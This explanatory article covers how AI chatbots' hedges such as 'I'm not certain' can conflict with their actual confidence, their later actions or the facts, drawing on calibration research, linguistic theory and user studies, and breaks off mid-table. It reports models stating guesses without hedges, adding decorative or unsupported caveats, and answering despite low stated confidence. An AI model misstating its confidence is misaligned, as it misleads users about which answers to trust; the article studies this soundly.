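# When an AI's stated uncertainty contradicts what it says

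## What it means for a hedge to conflict with an answer

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "probably", "I think" or "I'm not certain". Hedges are one kind of epistemic marker, which is any wording that signals how sure the speaker is, including words that strengthen a claim, such as "certainly". Large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, use these markers, and readers rely on them when deciding which parts of an answer to check. The markers are useful only if they agree with the rest of the answer, the model's own confidence, its later actions or the facts.

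Suppose a user asks a model about an obscure botanist, and the model writes, "I'm not certain, but Ilse Marten, a botanist, was born on 12 March 1931 in Graz." The user then asks the same question ten more times. All ten answers call Marten a botanist, but only one repeats 12 March 1931. Two give other days in 1931, and seven give other years between 1926 and 1934. Four answers name Graz as the birthplace, and the other six name Linz or Vienna. The doubt in the original answer therefore fits the date and the town but not the profession.

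### Why asking again gives another answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random, with likelier tokens picked more often. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that this step, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers. When the model reaches Marten's birth year, several years may each have a fair share of the probability. The sentence will be equally fluent whichever year is picked, so an exact date is poor evidence that the model knows the date.

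Users can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token. Commercial services still give varying answers at this setting because a busy server groups requests into batches of different sizes, and the batch size slightly alters the arithmetic. The probabilities over Marten's birth year also stay as evenly spread as before, but the user sees only the most probable year.

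Marten has a real counterpart. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They compare this to students bluffing in an exam and observe that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" where "sometime in autumn" would have been safer.

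The hedge and the date come from different stages of training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token on an enormous body of text, which gives it most of its facts but not the manner of an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a model at this stage completing "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name and then a jumble of web text. Fine-tuning continues the training on chosen examples, such as questions with good answers, and adjusts the model token by token. Reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts the model based on whole responses. People compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the language model until its responses score higher.

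Lambert describes the effect of this last step as largely a matter of style, and hedging is partly style too. Training can therefore make a model write "I'm not certain" more or less often without changing the spread of birth dates. Neither method by itself links the phrase to the spread.

### Four conflicts

Some conflicts are visible in the answer alone. The sentence about Marten opens with doubt and then gives a day, a month, a year and a town. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, raise the same problem with "probably March 10, 1879", where a reader cannot tell whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year. A hedge's scope is the part of the text it applies to, and "I'm not certain, but" leaves the scope unclear. The scope is clearer in an example from *MetaFaith* (2025), "Obama is an American politician, possibly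 born in 1961", where the hedge applies to the birth year but not to the profession.

A hedged answer can reasonably include an exact detail. Someone who half remembers a gravestone may have one precise date in mind and doubt it. But the model's answers about Marten vary by nine years, so "an Austrian botanist born around 1930" would fit them better than any exact date with a hedge. As Ellinger and Groh point out, a hedge leaves the factual claim unchanged. In longer texts, the conflict can become a plain inconsistency. For example, a model might write that Marten was "possibly" born in Graz and two paragraphs later, with no new evidence, explain her interest in alpine plants by "her native Graz".

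A sentence can be consistent in itself and still conflict with the model's other answers. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) measures this conflict by comparing two quantities. Decisiveness is how likely a claim seems from its wording alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. Intrinsic confidence is how firmly the model holds the claim, which the paper estimates by sampling 20 more answers and counting how many contradict it. With the ten extra answers about Marten, the model's intrinsic confidence is 1.0 for "botanist", 0.4 for Graz, 0.3 for the year 1931 and 0.1 for the full date.

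Suppose a reader takes "I'm not certain, but" to mean that each claim after it has an even chance of being true. The hedge then expresses too little confidence in the profession and too much in the date. Yona and colleagues call these errors unnecessary hedging and lack of hedging, and their faithfulness score, 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence, penalises both.

Here, a model is "confident" in an answer if it would probably give the same answer when asked again, as in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026). Resampling, which means asking the same question repeatedly, is only one way to estimate this. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared it with estimates from token probabilities and from the model's internal activations, and the three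 often disagreed about the same text.

A model's stated confidence can also conflict with what it does next. Suppose the user wants a catalogue entry for Marten and the model can search the web. The model writes "I'm not certain", runs no search, and enters 1931-03-12 in the date field. Conversely, a model can state a fact without hedging and then run several searches to confirm it.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on their verbalized confidence, meaning the confidence they state in their output, in words or as a number. They asked models for this confidence and scored their answers. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost a number of points announced in the prompt, and abstaining scored zero. With a penalty of 10 points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right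 is above 10/11, or about 91%. On very hard questions, the models still answered almost everything, even when their stated confidence implied that they should have abstained on many of them.

Stated confidence does predict some of what a model does, though. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question, rated their confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. The rating predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The two findings can both hold, because a rating may separate the answers a model will stand by from those it will drop even if the cut-off between them doesn't move when mistakes become more serious.

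The wording can also conflict with the truth. Suppose Marten was really a botanical illustrator. All ten answers call her a botanist, so a plain "Ilse Marten, a botanist" would match the model's confidence and still mislead the reader. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes", and better hedging cannot remove them unless the model has some sign that it is wrong.

### Too little hedging and too much

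On short factual questions, the usual failure is too little hedging. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models 142 questions, each once in full and once without the name or phrase that identifies its subject. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge. Their coding counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but not "likely", so the figure would be somewhat lower on a broader definition. Hedging was only a weak sign of error, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. Sadi and colleagues asked each version only once, so their data cannot separate unhedged guesses from honest mistakes.

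Current models can also err in the opposite direction. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, gave 12 models paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked for revisions that would hold up under peer review. In paragraphs that analyse results, OpenAI's GPT-6-astra produced 1.30 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. It added almost none when asked only to polish the text.

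Liao and colleagues call a caveat "unsupported" only if it has no basis in the source material, and they count a limitation that appears there as ordinary caution. Even that standard does not settle the matter. Two PhD students checked a selection of GPT-6-astra's changes against the full papers and found that most of its outright retractions corrected real overstatements, while most of the added qualifications told a careful reader nothing new. Counting hedges would not have shown this difference. It would also not help with Marten, where deleting "I'm not certain" fixes the claim about her profession but makes the claim about her birth date worse.

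### Calibration and discrimination

Faithful calibration, one of two comparisons that researchers call "calibration", is agreement between the confidence a model expresses and its intrinsic confidence. It doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. For example, a model's intrinsic confidence that Marten was born in 1931 might be 0.3. If readers give "possibly in 1931" a 0.3 chance of being true, the gap between expressed and intrinsic confidence is zero. If they give a plain "in 1931" a 0.95 chance, the gap is 0.65.

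Yona and colleagues compare whole models using conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), a score from 0 to 1 for faithful calibration that gives every confidence level equal weight. Without equal weighting, a model that is nearly always confident could score well by asserting everything. In 2026, Gani and colleagues refined the score as cMFG*, which averages over only the range of confidence that a model shows.

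A model is factually calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If it gives 100 birth years with 70% confidence in each and 70 are right, it is calibrated at that level; if 50 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Calibration describes the whole batch, so it doesn't guarantee that any one answer is right.

Discrimination is how well a confidence signal separates correct answers from wrong ones. A model can lack it even when its factual calibration is perfect. Yona and colleagues describe a model that attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. Another model, also right on 60 of 100 questions, might state 90% for each correct answer and 80% for each wrong one. It discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated, because its average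 stated confidence is 86% and its accuracy is 60%.

The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer is expressed with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Sadi and colleagues coded unprompted wording for confidence and found an AUROC of 0.56.

An answer can be faithful but false, as with the unhedged claim that Marten was a botanist. Yona and colleagues prefer faithfulness as a target partly because a model can in principle report how much its answers vary without knowing which of them is true.

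### Decorative hedges

A hedge is decorative if its wording would be the same whatever the answer and however confident the model was, so it carries no information. Suppose the user asks the same model when Carl Linnaeus was born, and every sample says 1707. If the reply still begins "I'm not certain, but", the phrase is probably a habit. It suited the answer about Marten's birth date, but the model would probably have included it anyway, and the user couldn't have known that from that answer alone.

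Whether a model's hedges track its confidence is better tested by comparing two equally obscure botanists, one on whom its sampled answers agree and one on whom they vary, than by comparing an obscure botanist with a famous one. Yona and colleagues warn that a model may learn to express doubt through a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare. That model would hedge on Marten and answer plainly on Linnaeus, so its hedges would seem to track its confidence. If both obscure botanists get the same hedge, the hedge depends on how obscure the name is.

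*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) notes that earlier work does not distinguish performed hesitancy from genuine epistemic marking. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, offer some indirect evidence on how much the two differ. For 13 models and 11 datasets, they computed the average intrinsic confidence behind each marker. If a model chose its markers by confidence, the averages for "perhaps" and "very likely" should clearly differ. Instead, the markers' averages were close together. Within a dataset, their standard deviation was typically 8% to 29% of the mean, depending on the model.

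The models ranked their markers in a fairly consistent order across tasks. For most models, however, the order became much less consistent when Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge. For those models, whether a sentence has a hedge seems more informative than which hedge it has.

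## Marking which claims a hedge covers

Before a hedge can be compared with a model's confidence, annotators, who mark the claims and hedges in a text, have to decide which claims the hedge covers. Viadrina's *Hedging*, a survey of the linguistic literature, concludes that no word is a hedge in itself and that a definitive list of hedges is impossible. Annotators therefore have to judge from context whether each word or phrase is a hedge.

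### Hedges on the claim and hedges on the speaker

Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, used the term for words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". In the experiments Lakoff built on, people ranked animals by how well they fit the category "bird", with robins at the top, chickens lower and penguins lower still. Lakoff treated category membership as a matter of degree, from 0 to 1, and described hedges by how they change it. "Sort of" raises the middling values and sharply lowers the highest, so "a penguin is sort of a bird" is true or close to it, and "a robin is sort of a bird" is false. "Technically" means that something meets a category's definition but lacks another important feature. Lakoff's example is Richard Nixon, who was technically a Quaker but did not have the religious and ethical views typical of Quakers.

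These degrees are not probabilities. On Lakoff's rough scale, a man of 5 feet 11 inches is tall to degree 0.8, and someone who has just measured him can give that rating without any doubt about his height. Similarly, a biographer who knows Ilse Marten's career in detail might call her "technically a botanist", and an annotator would be wrong to count "technically" as a sign of low confidence.

*On hedging in physician-physician discourse* (Prince, Frader and Bosk, 1982) distinguishes two kinds of hedge in conversations between doctors in a paediatric intensive-care unit. An approximator changes the claim, as in "his feet were sort of blue". A shield weakens the speaker's commitment to the claim without changing the claim, as in "I think his feet were blue".

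An approximator such as "about" widens the range of dates that would make a claim true, but a shield such as "I think" doesn't. If Marten was born in 1932, "about 1931" is still true, but "I think it was 1931" gives the wrong year. Annotators should therefore keep the approximator inside the claim ("born about 1931") and record the shield separately.

This division is worth keeping because a checker who reads "about 1931" needs to know whether 1932 would count as an error. The survey quotes an objection by the linguist Skelton that the division seems "sustainable only in the abstract". People do often say "about 1931" because they are unsure of the year, so the same phrase can both give an approximate date and express doubt.

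Many shields are what Urmson (1952), in *Parenthetical verbs*, called parenthetical verbs, such as "think" and "believe", used in phrases that can stand at the start, middle or end of a sentence. Urmson held that some of them serve "to weaken the claim to truth". Simons (2007), in *Observations on embedding verbs, evidentiality, and presupposition*, adds that the embedded clause carries the main point in such sentences. In "I think Marten was born in Graz", the claim to check is therefore that Marten was born in Graz, not that the speaker thinks so.

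*Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) sorts shields by how they weaken commitment. Attitudinal hedges, such as "I suspect" and "if I'm not mistaken", attribute a weak attitude to the speaker. Evidential hedges, such as "reportedly" and "apparently", point to a kind of evidence that people usually regard as unreliable. The paper also puts "perhaps" and "might" in this group. "Frankly" is a qualifier but not a hedge, because it makes a statement blunter without weakening it.

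"Reportedly" also adds a second claim, since "Marten was reportedly born in Graz" implies that somebody reported it. If nobody did, the sentence misleads even if she was born there, so the annotator should list the report as a separate claim. A hedge also doesn't have to mention the speaker. In *Hedging in discourse*, van Elswyk points out that "Theresa thinks the monstera wilted" is a weak answer to "Which plant wilted?", although it doesn't mention the speaker's doubts. A chatbot's "some biographers give Graz" is the same kind of hedge.

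Speakers use other hedges to be polite. According to the survey, Brown and Levinson, who studied politeness across languages, held that speakers hedge to save their own face or the listener's. A colleague who writes "I think you may have the wrong year" may already have checked the birth certificate. Speakers also hedge so that they can later say a claim was only tentative. An annotator often can't tell these motives from doubt by the wording alone, but the setting helps. A hedge on a correction, criticism or advice may well be polite, so the annotator can mark it as such and leave it out of comparisons with the AI's confidence until resampling gives a reason to include it.

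### The question decides whether a word hedges

The same words can hedge in one conversation and not in another. Van Elswyk's test is to put "I don't know. But" in front of the answer. If someone asks "Which plant wilted?", the reply "I don't know. But I think that the monstera wilted" is natural, so "I think" is a hedge. If someone asks "Do you think that the monstera wilted?", the same reply makes no sense, because the question is about the speaker's opinion and "I think" is part of a full answer to it.

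The test gives the same result for "probably" and "might". If a user asks "Could Marten have been born in Graz?", the reply "She could have been" is an unhedged answer about what is possible. If the user asks where she was born, the same words are a hedge. An annotator who sees only the model's answers, or a program that counts words from a list, will confuse the two cases. The exception is a parenthetical verb at the end of a sentence. In van Elswyk's examples, "The monstera wilted, I think" hedges after the first question and sounds wrong after the second.

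### Real and apparent contradictions

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that some statements sound contradictory although both halves could be true. One example is "The monstera wilted, but I don't know that it did", since a plant can wilt without the speaker knowing. The usual explanation is that speakers who state something plainly signal that they know it, so the speaker here takes back in the second half what they signalled in the first. Van Elswyk supports this by pointing out that "How do you know?" is a natural reply to "The monstera wilted" but an odd one to "The monstera wilted, I think".

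Benton and van Elswyk use the same idea to explain what a hedged assertion commits a speaker to. Speakers are responsible for being in the position they claim to be in, and the weaker that position, the less responsible they are for the truth of the claim. Someone who says "I think Marten was born in Graz" doesn't have to know it, but does have to think it on reasonable grounds. Someone who would have named Linz just as readily has misrepresented their position despite the hedge. Benton and van Elswyk leave open whether a hedged assertion is really an assertion or a different act, such as guessing. In *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk adds that a hedge changes which attitude a listener is entitled to form.

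Annotators can treat a hedge as consistent with an admission of ignorance that follows it, as in "Marten, I believe, was born in Graz, but I don't know that she was". A claim to know contradicts the hedge before it, or at least makes the hedge pointless, as when a chatbot writes that Marten was "perhaps" born in Graz and adds that it knows this from the parish register.

Yalcin (2007) found a kind of conflict that remains even when nobody is asserting the sentence. "It is raining and it might not be raining" sounds as bad as Moore's sentences, and it still makes no sense after "Suppose" or in an "if" clause. By contrast, Ninan (2014) notes in *Relational semantics and domain semantics for epistemic modals* that there is nothing wrong with "Suppose it is not raining and I don't know that it's not raining". The conflict in Moore's sentences therefore seems to come from the act of asserting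 them, while the conflict in Yalcin's seems to come from their content.

Yalcin concluded that such sentences are contradictory and devised a logic in which they are. Schulz (2010) objected that this logic cannot deal with reasoning from uncertain premises. In Yalcin's logic, "it must be raining" follows from "it is raining", yet someone who is 70% sure of rain may be quite sure that it doesn't have to be raining. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Embedding Epistemic Modals*, explain the same observations within the orthodox view, on which "might" describes what some person or group knows. For annotators, the test matters more than this dispute. If a combination still sounds wrong after "suppose", one half has to be removed. If it sounds fine there, the problem is in what the speaker claims to know, and a hedge in the right place will fix it.

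Other combinations only look contradictory. "Marten was probably born in 1931, but it might have been 1932" is consistent, because "probably" leaves other years open.

### Why "I'm not sure, but it's 1931" is acceptable

People often say things like "I'm not sure, but it's 1931", and listeners take them as guesses, even though such sentences ought to fail by these tests. Van Elswyk marks "I don't know. But the monstera wilted" as defective and shows that adding "I think" repairs it. *Assertion is Weak* (Mandelkern and Dorst, 2022) rejects "I have no idea when the war started, but the war started in 1760".

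"I'm not sure, but it's 1931" probably sounds acceptable because listeners hear the opening as a hedge on what follows, not as a separate report about the speaker. Mandelkern and Dorst accept a similar sentence, "The war—I'm just guessing here, I don't know—started in 1760", and suggest that the speaker is either asserting what their guess is or both stating a date and hedging it. Both analyses also work for a hedge at the start of a sentence. The answer's shortness probably helps too, since "It's 1931" is nearly as short as "1931". Mandelkern and Dorst find "Joe, but I'm not sure he will" a fine answer to a question about who will win, because the listener can fill in "I think", but they do not accept the full sentence "Joe will win, but I don't know".

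The deeper disagreement is about what a speaker needs in order to make an unhedged statement. Benton and van Elswyk favour the view that speakers should state without a hedge only what they know. Mandelkern and Dorst argue that belief is enough, and that it can be weak. In one example, Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in a lottery and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. Asked who will win, a colleague can reasonably say "It'll be Claire", although her chance is only one in four. Mandelkern and Dorst explain Moore's sentences by a rule that speakers must act as if they were certain while making a statement. The rule lapses when the statement ends, which is why "The war started in 1760. I don't know if that's right" is acceptable as two sentences.

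Mandelkern and Dorst's best evidence is that "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost" sounds as wrong to them as Moore's own examples. A rule that people should assert only what they know cannot explain this, since people know many things they wouldn't bet their lives on. The weak point is their rule about acting certain, which they call "deeply puzzling" and admit only describes the pattern for now. Defenders of the knowledge view also dispute some of the examples. They think a contestant who has just admitted ignorance sounds better saying "My guess is that the war started in 1760" than stating the year flatly. Both sides rely mainly on their own sense of what sounds right.

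On either view, the annotator records "I'm not sure, but it's 1931" as a hedge on 1931, not a contradiction. The views differ when a model whose intrinsic confidence in that year is 0.3 plainly states "born in 1931". The model has overstated its position if plain statements signal knowledge, but it may not have if they signal only a best guess. The knowledge view seems the better guide for chatbots, because a user who looks up a birth date is not inviting guesses the way a game-show host is. Mandelkern and Dorst themselves allow that some settings, such as testimony under oath, call for more than belief.

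"I'm not sure, but it's 12 March 1931" is no more contradictory than the version with only the year. It passes the same tests, and "I think" fits into it just as easily, but it can be a worse guess. Mandelkern and Dorst propose that speakers balance accuracy against informativeness, and that informativeness depends on the question. If the user asked only for the year, the day and month add nothing to the answer and lower the model's confidence in it from 0.3 to 0.1. If the user asked for the full date, an exact guess may be reasonable even if it is probably wrong. In another of their examples, 98 people have accepted an invitation and each is 99% likely to come. "Ninety-eight" is a normal answer to "How many guests will be there?", even though the chance that all 98 will come is only 37%. This argument rests on their theory, and an experiment could still show that an exact date after a hedge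 bothers readers more than a year alone does.

### How researchers have annotated scope

Computational linguists began annotating scope on a large scale with scientific and medical text. The BioScope corpus, which Hungarian researchers published in 2008, covers more than 20,000 sentences from radiology reports, biology papers and abstracts. Two linguists independently marked the shortest word or phrase that expressed doubt and the longest stretch of the sentence that it affected, and a third settled their disagreements. For an adverb or a verb such as "may", that stretch usually runs from the marker to the end of the clause. In "Marten may have studied in Vienna", it would be "may have studied in Vienna".

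In 2010 the CoNLL conference held a competition, called a shared task, based on this work. Finding the biomedical sentences that contained a hedge was fairly easy. The best system's F-score, which combines the share of correct items a system finds with the share of its finds that are correct, was 86.4 out of 100. Finding the exact scope of a hedge was much harder, and the best system scored 57.3. A scope counted as correct only if the system identified the hedge and both ends of the stretch of text it covered.

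This kind of annotation has two limits for work on chatbots: it stops at the end of the sentence, so it misses conflicts between sentences, and it was designed for formal prose. In a study of hedges in informal writing, Mamani Sanchez observes that earlier automatic methods focused on formal language and on whether a hedge was speculative, without considering the speaker.

Recent studies of chatbots tend to use another language model to mark which claims a hedge covers. Yona and colleagues showed Gemini Ultra a few worked examples and had it extract the claim from each answer and score how decisively it was stated. Their answers were short and usually contained a single claim, so it was rarely unclear what a hedge covered. They also excluded doubt expressed by listing alternatives, as in "either Graz or Linz". In a longer answer, someone still has to decide which claims each hedge covers.

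### A worked example

Suppose a user asks "Who was Ilse Marten?" and the model gives this answer:

1. I'm not certain, but Ilse Marten, a botanist, was born on 12 March 1931 in Graz.
2. She reportedly studied in Vienna and wrote about 40 papers on alpine plants.
3. She may have joined the university's herbarium in 1958.
4. At 27, she was the youngest botanist on its staff.
5. A street in her native Graz bears her name, though she might not have been born there.

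The first step is to split the answer into claims that could be true or false separately. Approximators such as "about" stay with their claims, so "about 40 papers" is not split. Details the text takes for granted also count as claims, so "her native Graz" gets its own row in the table below.

The next step is to check each possible hedge against the user's question to confirm that it is one, then attach it to the claims it might cover. Here the user asked about Marten, not about anyone's opinions or what is possible, so "I'm not certain", "reportedly", "may" and "might" all count as hedges.

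| Claim | Hedge | Relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Marten was a botanist | probably none | |
| 1b. She was born on 12 March 1931 | "I'm not certain" | |
| 1c. She was born in Graz | "I'm not certain" | |
| 2a. She studied in Vienna | "reportedly" | |
| 2b. She wrote about 40 papers on alpine plants | "reportedly", or none | |
| 3a. She joined the herbarium | "may", or none | |
| 3b. She joined in 1958 | "may" | 3a |
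| 4a. She was 27 at the time | none | 1b, 3b |
| 4b. She was the youngest botanist on its staff | none | 1a, 3a |
| 5a. A street in Graz bears her name | none | |
| 5b. She was born in Graz ("native") | none, then "might not" | 1c |

Grammar sometimes shows which claims a hedge covers. In sentence 1, "a botanist" is an aside, and what applies to the rest of a sentence usually doesn't apply to an aside. Someone who replies "That's not true" is denying that Marten was born on that day or in that town, not that she was a botanist. The most natural reading is therefore that the hedge covers the date and the town but not the profession. In sentence 2, "reportedly" might cover both verbs or only the first. In sentence 3, the doubt may be about whether Marten ever joined the herbarium, or only about whether she joined in 1958. When grammar doesn't settle the scope, the annotator should record both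 readings.

The choice of which claims a hedge covers can change the faithfulness score. The confidence figures from the ten extra answers were 1.0 for "botanist", 0.4 for Graz and 0.1 for the full date. If readers again give a hedged claim a 0.5 chance of being true and a plain one 0.95, sentence 1 scores 0.82 when the hedge covers the date and the town. The score falls to 0.67 when the hedge covers all three claims, because this overstates the doubt about the profession. It also falls to 0.67 when the hedge covers only the date, because this understates the doubt about the town.

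The annotator supposes that each hedged claim in turn is false and looks for later claims that would lose their support. For example, if Marten was not born in 1931, she was probably not 27 in 1958. If she never joined the herbarium, she can't have been the youngest botanist on its staff.

The answer turns out to contain three conflicts:

- Sentence 5 contradicts itself. "Her native Graz" takes her birthplace as settled, and the end of the sentence leaves it open. "Suppose Graz is her native town and she might not have been born there" is no better, so moving the doubt to another sentence won't help. The model has to drop either "native" or the doubt.
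- Sentence 4 states her age without a hedge, although the age depends on a doubtful birth date and a doubtful starting year. Even if 1958 is right, the birth years in the ten extra answers would make her anything from 23 to 32.
- Sentence 4 also takes it for granted that she joined the herbarium. This is a conflict only if "may" in sentence 3 covers the joining as well as the year.

The exact date in sentence 1 is not on the list, because precision alone doesn't contradict a hedge. Sentence 2 isn't on the list either, but its "reportedly" can be checked by looking up whether anyone has reported that Marten studied in Vienna.

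## What readers take from a qualified answer

The scores for the entry on Ilse Marten are based on the assumption that readers give a hedged claim a 0.5 chance of being true and a plain one 0.95. Real readers would differ in the numbers they give, and they judge a claim by the rest of the answer as well as by whether it is hedged.

### From words to probabilities

The UN's climate panel publishes a scale for its reports, on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. A chatbot's hedges come without a scale, so each reader has to decide what probability they mean. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found people differ widely in what they count as "very confident".

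Readers seem to differ most over phrases that express moderate confidence. In experiments reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), participants mostly agreed on how to treat clear certainty and clear doubt. They differed greatly on phrases in between, with some relying on the answer and others looking it up.

Readers can interpret a percentage confidence label in different ways. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight American chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, and showed them mock-ups of a chat about a drug's side effects with confidence labels such as "85%". Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several changed their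 interpretation during the interview. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each interpretation is, but someone who thinks "85%" means the system has already checked the answer will check it less than someone who takes it as a 15% chance of error.

Readers agree more on which hedges express greater confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared answers that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". According to UC Irvine (2025), where the researchers work, participants' confidence in the answers rose significantly at each step. A model can therefore probably convey that it is surer of Marten's profession than of her birthplace, but it is much less likely to convey that its confidence in Graz is 0.4 rather than 0.6.

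### Readers treat plain answers as confident ones

Zhou and colleagues measured reactions to the wording alone. They showed 25 people 106 questions each about the capitals of little-known countries, along with only the opening words of a reply from an AI called Marvin, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose between relying on Marvin and looking up the answer later. Nearly 90% relied on Marvin when the opening expressed certainty, and about 90% chose to look up the answer when it expressed doubt. They relied on Marvin as often after plain openings, such as "The answer is", as after certain ones.

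Mandelkern and Dorst accept that a plain statement may be only a best guess, but Zhou's participants treated plain statements much like "I'm certain". A model that states Marten's birth year without a hedge is therefore likely to mislead such readers.

A 90% reliance rate shows how many readers were confident enough in a plain answer to rely on it, not that they thought it had a 0.9 chance of being right. In later rounds of the experiment, relying on Marvin earned one point if he was right and lost one if he was wrong, while looking up the answer scored zero. Relying on him was therefore the better choice whenever he was more likely to be right than wrong. The reliance rate would probably be lower if a wrong answer lost more points.

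Steyvers and colleagues had 301 participants each estimate the probability that 40 individual answers to exam-style questions were correct, in subjects from science to the humanities. Participants consistently guessed too high when they saw the models' default answers and explanations. The researchers measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This error was much larger for people's estimates than for the models' internal confidence. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, people's estimates improved, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

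Readers can also learn how reliable a particular system's hedges are. Later in Zhou's experiment, new groups of 25 people answered 50 questions each, this time seeing Marvin's full answer and getting feedback after every choice. For one group, Marvin sounded certain only when he was right and doubtful only when he was wrong. In the early rounds, these participants relied on 94% of his certain answers and 7% of his doubtful ones. After about 20 rounds, the figures were 99% and about 1%.

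A second group saw five confidently worded wrong answers among the first 20 questions. They chose correctly 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% in the remaining 30, when Marvin's wording was reliable again. A third group instead saw five right answers worded with doubt. They scored 66% in the early rounds but recovered to 98%, so the confident mistakes did more lasting damage than the needless hedges.

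The groups were small, and Zhou and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying. It was also unusually easy to learn how to use the hedges, because every hedged answer in the reliable rounds was wrong. Hedges are harder to use in practice, because many hedged answers are right.

### Doubt that falls at random

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) varied only the hedge in an AI's answers. The researchers gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot, with few changes, and presented as coming from a fictional search engine. Half of these answers were wrong.

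One of the three groups saw no hedges. For the other two, a hedge replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" in half the answers. One of these two groups saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The hedges appeared at random, regardless of whether the answer was right or wrong.

| Group | People | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Answered correctly when the AI was wrong |
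|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% | 33.0% |
| First-person doubt | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal doubt | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% | 64.7% |

First-person doubt significantly lowered people's agreement with the AI and raised their overall accuracy, compared with no hedging. Impersonal doubt changed both in the same direction, but not significantly. An exploratory analysis of the questions the AI got wrong suggests that accuracy rose because people caught more of its errors. They still answered fewer of those questions correctly than people who had no AI.

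These hedges, like the decorative ones described earlier, carried no information about which answers were wrong. They probably helped because the system was wrong half the time, so people had good reason to distrust any of its answers. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the unhedged ones. If the system had been right 95% of the time, the same hedges would mostly have led people to check correct answers.

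Within each group, agreement was lower for hedged answers than for unhedged ones, and the drop was larger in the impersonal group, although first-person doubt looks stronger in the table. In the impersonal group, agreement fell from 84.7% for unhedged answers to 70.9% for hedged ones, a significant drop. In the first-person group, it fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not significant. Perhaps "I'm not sure" makes readers warier of the whole system, including its unhedged answers, while "It's unclear" mainly makes them doubt the answer it introduces.

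Participants' written comments afterwards fit this explanation. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the doubt to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often attributed it to conflicting information or a hard question. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again, scoring 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges and 3.36 for the impersonal group. People who rate answers for chatbot training seem to dislike doubt too, since Zhou and colleagues found that they mark hedged answers down.

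Neither agreement nor accuracy differed significantly between the two kinds of doubt, so the experiment is a weak basis for choosing between them, but it shows that readers look for a reason behind a hedge. A few of Kim's participants thought the system was protecting itself, and one wrote that it hedged "to absolve it of responsibility". Someone who reads hedges as legal disclaimers has little reason to check a hedged answer more carefully than any other.

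### Doubt that falls on the mistakes

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested hedges that carried information. The study used recordings of a puzzle game in which a human Helper, who knows the target pattern but normally can't see the AI Worker's board, tells the Worker which pieces to place. In the study, 210 people in the UK read the recordings from the Helper's side and said whether they would accept each move or step in. The AI had chosen the right piece in only 36% of these moves.

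Each participant saw one of five versions, with 41 to 43 people per version:

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
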